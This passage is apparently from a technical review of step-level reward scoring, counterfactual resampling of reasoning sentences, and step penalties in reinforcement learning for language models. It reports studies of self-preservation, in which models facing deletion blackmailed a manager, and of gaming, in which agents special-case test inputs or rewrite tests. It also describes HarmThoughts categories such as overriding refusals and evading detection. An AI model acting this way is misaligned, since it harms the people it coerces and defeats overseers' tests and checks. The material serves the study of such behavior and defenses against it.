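$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

This is a kind of average over the reference model's possible continuations, weighted toward the best ones. A step's score is the change in that average, so in principle it measures the step's effect on the outcome, as a sampled label does.

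In practice, training checks only the total score for each finished answer. Jia and colleagues point out that this puts the same pressure on every step, whether or not the step caused the result. They argue that the scorer therefore can't reliably tell a faulty step from the sound steps before it.

### Prompted judges and ProcessBench

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that scores reasoning according to written instructions. It needs no further training, so there is no training loss, and the instructions determine what the score measures. Judging each step in a separate call can use a lot of compute. Mang and colleagues estimate about 200 calls for ten 20-step solutions to one problem. Requesting all the step labels in one call avoids most of these calls.

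Zheng and colleagues introduced ProcessBench in 2025 to test how well scorers find errors. It has about 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level, and people marked the first wrong step in each or confirmed that there was none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on error-free ones, so a scorer that approves every solution gets zero. One scorer that Jia and colleagues trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels approved 91.3% of the error-free solutions in the hardest set but found the first error in only 4.2% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 8.1.

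The weakest-link result below comes from Jia and colleagues. The other results come from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), whose method is called TIPS.

| Scorer | Source of labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | none | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | outcomes | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | none | 79.4 |
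| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | sampling and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | people | 56.5 |
| Weakest link, 7 billion | outcomes | 40.2 |
| EurusPRM (from PRIME), first stage | outcomes | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on *Math-Shepherd* data | sampling | 28.9 |

The scorers differ in size, base model and data, so most of these gaps don't isolate the effect of the labels. The two based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are easier to compare, and the one trained on human labels scored almost twice as high as the one trained on sampled labels. Evaluation details also affect the results. Fan and colleagues list 46.6 for the second stage of EurusPRM, while Jia and colleagues list 31.3. EurusPRM's scores have no natural cutoff between right and wrong, so different thresholds may explain the gap.

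The prompted results suggest that anyone building a scorer should first try asking a capable reasoning model to score the steps. The mathematics may already be easy for it, and changing the definition of a bad step only requires editing the prompt.

### Finding the weakest link

Jia and colleagues start from the idea that a solution is correct only if all its steps are. Their scorer gives every partial solution a probability $p_t$ that it already contains an error. Only the outcome is known, so they have to combine these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution:

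$$\hat p=\sum_t w_tp_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

They then train $\hat p$ with cross-entropy against the outcome, counting a wrong final answer as 1. Parts with a higher error probability get more weight, and a smaller $\alpha$ increases the difference. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the combined value is 0.65 with $\alpha=1$ and 0.89 with $\alpha=0.2$. The plain average is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.9.

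The researchers use a weighted sum of the scores so that every part of the solution gets some share of the training signal. They also tried the maximum, which seems natural because one error spoils the solution, but the scorer then gave values near zero until the last step, where they jumped. The last partial solution is the whole solution, so the scorer could predict the outcome from it without using the earlier ones. The researchers also hold the sum's weights fixed when computing each gradient, because otherwise an early wrong guess about which step is at fault tends to reinforce itself.

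Using final-answer labels, the method averaged 37.6 on ProcessBench with a 3-billion-parameter model and 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model. The best competing methods scored 30.9 and 38.1, in a comparison that excluded scorers trained on human labels. The gain for the 7-billion-parameter model is small. The team also chose $\alpha$ using one of the four ProcessBench sets, so the method needed some step labels for tuning.

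In a separate, more encouraging experiment, the researchers reduced the human step labels in PRM800K to one label per solution, recording only whether it contained an error. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these labels scored 64.3, close to the score of the same model trained on every step label. When they replaced 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones but kept the label "correct", the score fell only to 62.0. One accurate label per trace may therefore be enough for a model to learn roughly where the errors are.

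### Rewarding only the verdict

TIPS trains a model to judge solutions. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and then predicts whether the answer is correct. The reward is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Nobody checks the step labels, but GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, so training reinforces careful checking when it leads to more accurate predictions.

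Fan and colleagues needed only 3,200 solutions with known outcomes to raise the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2, and that of the corresponding non-thinking model from 63.8 to 77.7. When the non-thinking model had to give its labels without writing thoughts first, the gain was 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Training the same model to solve problems didn't help, leaving its score at 62.8.

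They also offer an information-theoretic argument. Let $R$ be the model's representation of the solution before it starts thinking, $Z$ the written thoughts, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $P_e$ the share of wrong verdicts. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side measures how much the thoughts reveal about the step labels. The right side is large when the outcome is hard to guess at a glance, the verdicts are accurate, and the step labels largely determine the outcome. If both outcomes are equally likely at first, 10% of verdicts are wrong, and the step labels fully determine the outcome, the thoughts carry at least $1-0.47=0.53$ bits of information about the step labels.

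But the bound doesn't show that the judge can locate an error. The thought "this is wrong somewhere" also carries information about the step labels, and it would be enough to reach the verdict. Something like this happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose verdicts kept improving while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. The case for TIPS therefore depends on the measured results. Two annotators checked the non-thinking version on 60 solutions and found that it located the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38 of those 47.

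Getting better at finding errors also did little to help the model choose answers. When choosing one of eight solutions, the thinking model was 72.8% accurate before training and 73.3% accurate after. A perfect selector would have reached 78.1%.

### Outside mathematics

Jia and colleagues tested their weakest-link scorer on MMLU-Pro-CoT, a set of reasoning traces from 14 fields including law, health and physics. It scored 46.0, not far behind the 49.5 of a model trained on every step label. But it recognized only 33% of the error-free traces as error-free, and the fully supervised model only 36%. Penalizing the steps that these models flagged would therefore also penalize most of the sound traces.

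On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first bad action by an agent using tools, TIPS raised the average accuracy of three models by 2.5 to 5.4 points, and the best model reached 49.1%. Fan and colleagues note that an agent can fail by leaving something out or by exploring without making progress, so a failed run may contain no clearly wrong step. This weakens the link between outcomes and steps that the method relies on.

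### Labels for an unwanted pattern

Final answers don't provide labels for whether a step shows the unwanted pattern. If gaming a test works, scoring steps by sampled continuations will give a high score to the plan to game it. Weakest-link training and TIPS have the same problem if they use the task's outcome.

Both could instead label the whole trace by whether the pattern appears anywhere in it. This label fits the weakest-link assumption better than the correctness of a mathematical answer does, because a trace contains the pattern exactly when at least one step shows it, whereas a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. Labeling whole traces would also take people less time than labeling every step. The experiment with reduced PRM800K labels suggests that this could work, although it covered only mathematical errors.

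Two problems would remain. The score measures whether the pattern has appeared by a given point, so it can locate the first instance but not later ones. The scorer may also penalize a harmless step that usually accompanies the pattern. Jia and colleagues' proof assumes that no sound partial solution is overwhelmingly more common in bad traces than in good ones. If agents open the test file mainly when they are about to game it, the scorer may penalize "let me look at the tests". It would help to collect traces with and without the pattern on the same tasks, including some where the agent opens the test file and doesn't game it.

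The convention of stopping the labels at the first error makes little sense here either, because a padded sentence doesn't make the next one padding. The labels have to continue to the end of the trace.

### Scoring unsafe reasoning

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels reasoning that leads models to comply with harmful requests. Its 16 categories include overriding an impulse to refuse, inventing a benign motive for the user, and planning how to avoid detection. Two groups of four annotators labeled a total of 691 sentences, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labeled the full set of 56,931 sentences for \$22.38. Its overall mix of labels closely matched the human one, but the labels on individual sentences could still be wrong.

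Scorers were good at separating harmful sentences from safe ones, but much worse at assigning the full set of 16 labels. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, scored above 0.85 F1 on the two-way task. On the 16 labels, probes scored only 0.46 to 0.50, the best prompted judge scored 0.56, and a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.64. Some judges failed to label certain sentences, often because they refused to process harmful text. Accuracy figures for "harmful" in general are therefore a poor guide for someone who wants to train out only one kind of rationalization.

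Reasoning steps are hard to label partly because the right label can depend on what follows. The sentence "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, and as an empty disclaimer if it goes on to help. A process reward model that reads only up to the end of the sentence can't distinguish these cases. A judge that reads the whole trace can, but a penalty based on its label would punish the sentence for what came after it. If most such sentences preceded harmful compliance, training would teach the model to stop mentioning the law. Meek and colleagues' rule of labeling a sentence the same way whatever follows seems safer for training, though context-dependent labels are more useful for diagnosis.

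Even a perfect scorer of rationalizations would often have nothing to flag. In 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, Kakkar and colleagues found no safety remark, excuse or override in the five sentences before the harmful content began. Penalizing excuses would barely affect those traces, so a developer would also have to target the harmful content itself.

Simpler scorers are easy to satisfy for the wrong reasons:

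- *RAPO* (2026) counts a sentence as safe reasoning if it contains a string such as "risk", "illegal" or "safe". It reports that this is accurate enough for measuring how much safe reasoning a trace contains. As a reward, it would also pay for "this is illegal, so use a false name".
- *SFCoT* (2026) adds up a word-list check, a small language model's judgment and a check against the wider context, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A step that fails only the contextual check can still score 0.8 out of 1.
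- *SAVeR²* (2026) has a judge score the reasoning text as a whole. It gives half a point for covering every risk in a prepared summary and half for containing nothing harmful. A model could list the risks, think nothing harmful and still give a harmful answer without losing any of this part of the reward.

Safety work also distinguishes between what a step is and what it leads to. A score used to remove a reasoning pattern should describe the reasoning itself. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) instead instructs its judge to predict whether the final response will be harmful. *Chain of Risk* (2026) scores the reasoning and the answer separately on 20 principles, from 1 to 5, and records both the mean and the worst score. Recording the worst score is sensible because a trace with one severe violation (5) and nineteen clean scores (1) has a mean of only 1.2.

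### Rubrics against unjustified leaps

Mang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a scorer can reduce an unwanted pattern. They targeted sudden, unsupported right answers, which they call Miracle Steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with requirements such as explicit links between steps. A 4-billion-parameter model then learned to reproduce Gemini's scores from 0 to 10. This scorer reached an F1 of 0.69 in detecting right answers with flawed reasoning, compared with 0.38 for an existing process reward model and 0.55 for a small model prompted with a list of the flaws. However, 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 were flawed.

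When the researchers used the rubric score as the reward instead of the outcome, leaps in the evaluation fell from 175 to 50 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this rise to longer derivations, which have more places where slips can occur. The reward was a single number for the whole solution, so training can reduce a step-level pattern without step-level credit if the scorer responds to the pattern. Gemini also judged the final results, but in human checks, its judgments agreed well with those of experts and didn't favor the rubric-trained model.

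Xie and colleagues assign rubric scores to individual steps. A judge records which step each rubric item applies to, and some items describe known pitfalls. On AIME 2025, 46.7% of attempts had a correct answer and no wrong step with step-level scores, up from 34.5% with one rubric score per answer. They compare each step's score with the scores at the same step number in other attempts at the problem. If every attempt makes the same unjustified leap at step 3, the relative score for that step is zero and training doesn't discourage the leap. A developer trying to remove a very common pattern would need a fixed penalty or some examples without the pattern.

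When a pattern is rare, most of the steps a scorer flags can be false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps contain a plan to game a test, and a scorer catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other steps. It will flag 18 steps correctly and 49 wrongly, so only 27% of the penalties will be correct. *HarmThoughts* doesn't test how scorers handle rare patterns, because about 69% of its sentences are harmful. Before using a scorer for training, a developer should measure its false alarms on ordinary reasoning from the policy, with the pattern at its natural frequency.

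## Finding the steps that changed the outcome

A step scorer can identify sentences that show an unwanted pattern, but it can't determine whether those sentences affected what the model did. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tested this in a scenario where a model working as an office assistant reads in company emails that a manager will wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. The paper examined traces in which four reasoning models resorted to blackmail. Replacing statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which any labeler would flag, barely changed how often the models went on to blackmail the manager. Sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect.

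A sentence can also look important because it predicts the outcome. Macar and colleagues had another model decide whether to interview job applicants. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had settled the decision. Penalizing sentences like this would probably change what the model writes without changing its behavior much.

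### Counterfactual importance

To measure what a sentence does, one can have the model write something else in its place, continue to the end many times, and compare the results. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turn this into a definition. For sentence $S_i$ in a trace:

1. Keep the text up to and including $S_i$, sample 100 continuations, and record the final answers $A_{S_i}$.
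2. Keep only the text before $S_i$ and sample 100 continuations. Each begins with a new sentence $T_i$ and ends in an answer $A'_{S_i}$.
3. Discard the continuations in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. A small language model turns both sentences into vectors, and the pair counts as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in the data.
4. Compute how far apart the two distributions of answers are:

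$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

The third step makes this measure different from the advantage. Suppose the model returns to the same idea in a fraction $r$ of the resamples, and having that idea rather than another changes the chance of some outcome by $\Delta$. The baseline $V$ includes the resamples that repeat the idea, so the advantage is only

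$$Q-V=(1-r)\,\Delta$$

With $\Delta=0.45$ and $r=0.9$, the advantage is 0.045. An ingrained habit therefore gets hardly any credit or blame, however much it affects the outcome. Discarding the repeats recovers the full $\Delta$, but at $r=0.9$ only about 10 of the 100 continuations remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become erratic below roughly that number.

The divergence also doesn't show the direction of an effect, because it is positive whether a sentence makes an outcome more or less likely. Sampling noise inflates it too. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is simpler to subtract one probability from the other, as Macar and colleagues did for the hiring decisions.

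### Which sentences mattered in mathematics

Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on ten competition problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace per problem, and the traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, managing uncertainty (which includes backtracking), consolidating results, checking, and stating the final answer.

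Planning and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than computing or recalling facts, although computing was the most common category, at 33% of sentences. Computing mattered most when the model instead had to answer immediately after each sentence, the method Zhai and colleagues used to measure padding. The two results are compatible because computation makes the answer available, but once the model has settled on a plan, it will often do the same computation anyway.

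In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, and its estimated accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal, and its accuracy jumps. The conversion leads to the right answer, which is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. A correctness scorer misses sentence 13 because the sentence contains no result. Forcing an immediate answer also misses it, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

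The outcome can also be a later sentence. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised by 0.39 the probability of a later sentence that starts on the 4s. The same method could trace how an early remark about a test leads to a plan to game it.

The second measure in *Thought Anchors* uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights between pairs of sentences and looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The receiver heads mostly concentrated on the same sentences, especially those involving planning, uncertainty management and checking. Switching off 512 receiver heads cut accuracy on a separate set of problems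 from 64% to 28%, while switching off other heads from the same layers cut it to 37%.

The third measure blocks all attention to one sentence and records how much the token predictions in each later sentence change. This isolates direct effects, while resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. The two measures correlated at only 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

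Resampling is the safest of the three methods for assigning blame to a step, because blocking attention puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training, and attention scores depend partly on a sentence's position in the trace. The results for sentence categories held up in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but that test used the same ten problems.

### Single tokens that sink a solution

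The fork can be smaller than a sentence. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at individual tokens and found some forks at punctuation marks. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, look for tokens after which success becomes much less likely. They sample $N=64$ continuations after every token to estimate the success rate $\hat p_t$, and call token $t$ a cliff if

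$$\hat p_{t-1}-\hat p_t>0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})+\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the drop, so the threshold for a token's drop is higher when the estimates are noisier. It ranges from 0.18 to 0.24.

Among 1,610 traces from seven small models on three mathematics benchmarks, 358 contained at least one cliff, for a total of 709. At one cliff, a model factoring 1,092 wrote a second 7 instead of a 3. But cliffs aren't always errors, and they don't always lead to a wrong answer. In another trace, the success rate fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at a later one, though neither token was the arithmetic mistake. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected itself and got the answer right. Of all traces with a cliff, 32% reached the right answer.

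Ko and colleagues checked the first cliff in each incorrect trace by sampling new continuations from just before and just after it. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% of those from after it. But for four of the seven models on the MATH500 benchmark, the average drop was only 9 to 15 percentage points. That is smaller than the smallest drop the rule could accept, so the detected drops were partly noise.

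We can roughly estimate from the paper's categories how many cliffs are false alarms. Ko and colleagues call a cliff "deterministic" if the model gave the token a probability above 99%. By the formula for $Q-V$, with $r$ now the token's own probability, such a token can't change the success rate by more than 0.01, so a measured drop of 0.18 must come from sampling noise or some other artifact. Deterministic cliffs make up about 29% of all cliffs, and near-certain tokens make up 64–78% of all tokens, depending on the model. If noise is equally likely to create a false cliff at any token, roughly 40% of the cliffs are false alarms.

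Ko and colleagues' training experiment fits this. They trained three models to prefer other tokens at the cliffs. This raised accuracy more at cliffs where the model had been unsure than at deterministic ones, where the original token's probability fell by at most 0.06 percentage points. They attribute the difference to how hard it is to train a model away from near-certain tokens, but changing those tokens would probably also have helped little. Anyone who selects steps by resampling should measure the selected steps again with fresh samples before training on them.

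### Measuring an unwanted behavior

None of these mathematical experiments would detect an undesired plan that succeeds. Suppose an agent repairing a program writes, "I'll special-case the inputs that the tests use." From that point, 60 of 100 continuations game the tests. When the agent instead writes a sentence with a different meaning, 15 of 100 do. Suppose also that gaming always passes the tests and honest work passes half the time.

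| | Games the tests | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 60% | 80% |
| Replacement | 15% | 57.5% |
| Effect of the original | +45 points | +22.5 points |

A search for drops in the pass rate would skip this sentence, because the sentence helped the model pass the tests. To find it, the developer has to record gaming as the outcome and keep the rest of the procedure. The same continuations then show that the sentence caused a large share of the gaming. The cliff rule, for instance, would be applied to rises in the gaming rate, and with 64 continuations on each side, a rise from 15% to 60% is well above its threshold of 0.22.

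The judge that decides whether a continuation gamed the tests should see only the actions, such as the code edits. If it also sees the reasoning, a sentence about special-casing may lead it to report gaming that never happened, which would make the sentence seem more harmful than it is.

The replacement should come from the model itself. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into reasoning that was heading toward blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there in 24.5% of cases when the sentence was handwritten, compared with 11.4% when it was the model's own. A developer who tests a step by pasting in a stock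 alternative may therefore wrongly conclude that the step doesn't matter.

### Ideas that come back and influence that spreads

The model may return to an idea after the sentence expressing it is removed. Suppose that 25 of the 100 continuations with a replacement return to special-casing, and 14 of those game the tests. Of the 75 that never return to it, only one games the tests. The overall gaming rate is still 15%, but it is about 1% when the plan never reappears, so the 45-point difference understates how much the plan matters.

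Macar and colleagues handle this with two measures. Resilience is the number of times they have to resample before an idea stays away. A stricter version of counterfactual importance counts only continuations in which the idea never reappears. All kinds of sentences in the blackmail traces looked about equally important by the ordinary measure, but planning stood out by the stricter one. Statements about survival had a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003 by the stricter measure and were the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four resamples. Macar and colleagues present this as a null result. It doesn't show that the models had no drive to preserve themselves, since a drive could act without appearing in the text.

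The stricter measure also has a weakness: it selects continuations by what happens later in them, so the two groups may differ in other ways. If the agent turns to special-casing only after an honest fix fails, the continuations without the idea are mostly ones where the honest fix worked. The drop to 1% would then partly reflect easier runs.

Some behavior has no pivotal step. In another experiment, a model read that a professor favored a particular wrong answer, and it often gave that answer without mentioning the professor. Macar and colleagues put increasingly long portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. Across 40 questions, the rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they included more sentences. The hint had biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often with the hint. Testing such a trace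 sentence by sentence would find many small effects but no single sentence to train on.

### What a comparison of branches can establish

According to Zhang's survey, such comparisons measure cause and effect if you restore the exact situation before a step, run the original step and an alternative from there, and treat both branches alike afterwards, with the same model continuing and the same scoring. The average difference in outcome is then an unbiased estimate of the step's effect. The estimate depends on the choice of alternative, model and scoring. In the example, the 45-point difference is relative to what this model would otherwise have written, and it could change if a different model continued the text.

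When a model reasons without tools, the text so far is almost all that a branch needs to restore, because the model computes its next token from that text. An agent also depends on files, web pages and running programs. If the agent created a file in turn 5 and a branch from turn 10 restores only the conversation, the branch may fail because the file is missing, and the failure will look like a result of whatever the agent did in turn 10.

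Old logs are less useful because they record only one branch. Zhang proves that without restoring the agent's earlier state or making strong extra assumptions, the log's text may not be enough to determine even whether a step helped or hurt. In one version of the argument, an agent either edits the code first or runs the tests first, depending on which of two tool messages it receives. The log omits these messages. Each appears half the time, and every run succeeds.

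| Omitted message | What the agent did | Result | Other choice, world A | Other choice, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Edited first | Success | Failure | Success |
| Y | Tested first | Success | Success | Failure |

Compared with testing first, editing first raises the average success rate by 0.5 in world A and lowers it by 0.5 in world B. The two worlds produce identical logs, so no analysis can tell them apart, however many runs the logs cover. Estimating causal credit from logs requires assuming that they contain everything that influenced both the choice and the result, and that the agent sometimes made each choice in the same circumstances.

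Even for pure text, feeding the words back in doesn't restore the model's state exactly. Rounding depends on how the software groups its calculations, so the probabilities come out slightly different and a continuation can take a different path. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared re-feeding with resuming from the model's stored internal state, using the same random seeds. Two identical resumes disagreed on 9–23% of estimates, meaning that a token's estimated effect changed sign or moved to or from zero. The disagreement rate was 14 to 28 percentage points higher when re-feeding was compared with resuming.

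Most of these changes were to or from zero, and they roughly canceled out on average. Re-feeding therefore has little effect on averages over many tokens, but it changes which individual tokens look critical. Matteson selected tokens with an effect of at least 0.5, once using re-feeding and once using resuming. Of the tokens selected by either method, between 34% and 90% were selected by both. The overlap was highest with 16 continuations per alternative, the most that Matteson tried. Software that fixes the order of the arithmetic eliminated the disagreement.

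### The cost of resampling

Continuations from a random point in a trace are on average about half as long as the trace. Resampling after each of $T$ tokens therefore generates about $NT^2/2$ tokens, and resampling after each of $M$ sentences about $NMT/2$. The continuations after one sentence also serve as the "before" group for the next sentence, so each boundary needs only one batch. For the average trace in *Thought Anchors*:

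| Method | Tokens to generate |
|---|---|
| 64 continuations after every token | 570 million |
| 100 continuations after every sentence | 30 million |
| 20 continuations after every sentence | 6 million |
| Reading attention weights | none |

The cliff analysis took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors. Sampling 20 continuations per turn for an agent run of 100,000 tokens and 50 turns would require generating 50 million tokens and restoring 1,000 copies of the environment. That may be practical for diagnosing a few hundred runs, but hardly for every run in training.

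Better statistical methods can reduce the amount of sampling needed. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens to see how answer probabilities change over the course of responses to 100 multiple-choice questions. With enough samples, the estimated probabilities are nearly flat for long stretches and change suddenly at a few forks. Neighboring positions in a flat stretch can therefore share samples. This makes sampling about 15 times as efficient within the flat stretches, and about 4 times as efficient if accuracy at the forks must stay the same.

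Testing fewer positions is riskier. When Bigelow and colleagues tested every 16 tokens instead of every 4, the error around forks more than doubled. Sharing samples also gave slightly worse estimates at the largest forks, which are the ones a developer most wants to find. It seems best to take a few samples at every sentence, then a large batch of new samples around the sentences that stand out. Pivotal token search saves computation differently, by repeatedly dividing the text to narrow down where the change occurs.

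Attention weights take very little compute to obtain by comparison. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong et al., 2025) gets them from one extra pass over the finished text and scores each token by the attention it receives from later ones. In 87% of trials, swapping a high-scoring token changed the words that followed more than swapping a low-scoring one did, but a change in wording may not change the outcome. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) scores whole steps in a similar way, and its high scores tend to fall on planning and self-checking, much as the resampling results would suggest.

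In *Thought Anchors*, however, a sentence's attention score correlated only weakly (0.22) with its measured effect on later sentences. One reason may be that information travels through several tokens to the answer, and *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) points out that raw attention weights don't show which of these routes matter.

Resampling can measure a step's effect on whichever outcome the developer cares about, but attention weights are also the same for every outcome. *AttnSR* (2026) uses attention to divide credit among an agent's steps, and has to take the sign of that credit from how the whole run turned out. If the agent considers gaming a test, writes that this would be cheating, and later does it anyway, the objection may receive as much attention as the plan. Penalizing steps by attention would then discourage both. Attention can still help decide where to resample first, but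 with a correlation of 0.22 it will miss many of the steps that mattered.

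## Using step scores and penalties in reinforcement learning

Step scores can be used in three parts of training: the reward, the advantage, or the choice of which rollouts to train on. The same scorer can improve a model when used in one part and ruin it when used in another.

### Where the score enters

The simplest method adds the average step score to the outcome reward. For rollout $i$ with outcome reward $R_i$ and step scores $r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,K_i}$, the new reward is

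$$R_i'=R_i+\frac{\beta}{K_i}\sum_k r_{i,k}$$

GRPO then normalizes these rewards within the group as usual. Every token in the rollout still gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't assign step-level credit even though it uses step scores.

Adding the scores to the advantage keeps the steps apart:

$$A_{i,k}=A_i+w\,c_{i,k}$$

Here $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, $w$ is a weight, and $c_{i,k}$ is the step's credit, usually its score minus a baseline, divided by a standard deviation. In the earlier example, the right answer had an advantage of $+1.73$ and included a remark about how test questions usually come out. A penalty of 1 on the remark leaves the remark with $+0.73$, so this rollout still reinforces it. Over many rollouts, though, the outcome term reflects only the remark's real effect on success, so a penalty of 1 is more than enough to discourage a remark that helps just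 a little.

Whether a penalty is applied before or after normalization also matters. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) penalizes rollouts whose internal activations resemble those of reward hacking, and argues for applying the penalty before normalization. Suppose all eight attempts pass the tests, four of them by rewriting the tests. Every advantage is then zero, so reducing the advantages by a percentage has no effect. If the developer instead lowers the four hacked rewards from 1 to 0.5 before normalizing, the advantages become $+1$ for the other four attempts and $-1$ for the hacked ones.

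But normalization also erases the size of the penalty. Lowering the four rewards to 0.99 would still give $+1$ and $-1$. If all eight attempts rewrote the tests, equal penalties would cancel out. Subtracting a fixed penalty after normalization preserves its size in both cases.

Filtering uses the scores only to select rollouts. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, call their version PROF. It samples more rollouts than it needs, for example 16, and trains on 8. With $R_i=1$ for right answers and $-1$ for wrong ones, it computes

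$$\text{consistency}_i=\Big[\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_k r_{i,k}-\lambda\,\mathbb 1\{K_i=1\ \text{or}\ K_i\ge K_{\max}\}\Big]R_i$$

The $\lambda$ term penalizes answers with only one step or too many steps. PROF ranks right and wrong answers separately and keeps a balanced number of each, favoring right answers with high step scores and wrong answers with low ones. The update uses only the outcome reward.

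Ye and colleagues compared average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Scores added to reward | PROF, right answers only | PROF, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding the scores to the reward was worse than not using them. The models wrote longer and longer answers full of repetitive steps, which raised the average score.

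PROF avoided this, but it is a fairly weak filter for bad reasoning. Claude judged that 26% of the right answers from the untrained 7B model contained flawed reasoning. Dropping the lower-scored half removed 66% of these flawed responses, while dropping a random half would have removed 50%. After training with PROF, 6% of right answers contained flawed reasoning, compared with 8% under GRPO.

Like penalties, filtering favors undesired behavior that the scorer misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalizing flagged rollouts and filtering them out both minimized detectable reward hacking but left high rates of undetectable hacking.

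### Sums and minimums

Summing the rewards from each step onward, as the process version of GRPO does, lets a policy easily raise its reward by padding the trace. A trace with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has a total of 2.0. If the model adds five trivial steps, such as restating the problem, and each scores 0.9, the total rises to 6.5, even though the bad step remains and the minimum score is still 0.2.

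Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, therefore credit the worst step. In their method, PURE, if step $w$ has the lowest score, the return of step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

Steps after the worst one get no credit or blame from the scorer. Steps before it get the same return as the worst step, on the grounds that they led the model there. To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE transforms the scores and then sums them as usual:

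$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

A low temperature $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At $T=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the three-step trace has a transformed total of 0.201, and adding the five trivial steps raises it only to 0.204.

In one training trace, the model wrote three preliminary thinking steps and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summed credit raised the probability of the thinking steps and lowered the probability of the wrong solution steps. If this happens often enough, the model learns to think about problems without solving them. PURE lowered the probability of every step, most of all the first wrong one.

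With summed credit, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. With PURE and no answer key, the best saved version averaged 48.3, the same as a model trained only on whether its answers were right. (The paper gives 49.3, but its five scores average 48.3.) Training with process rewards needed about 30% as many steps to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500.

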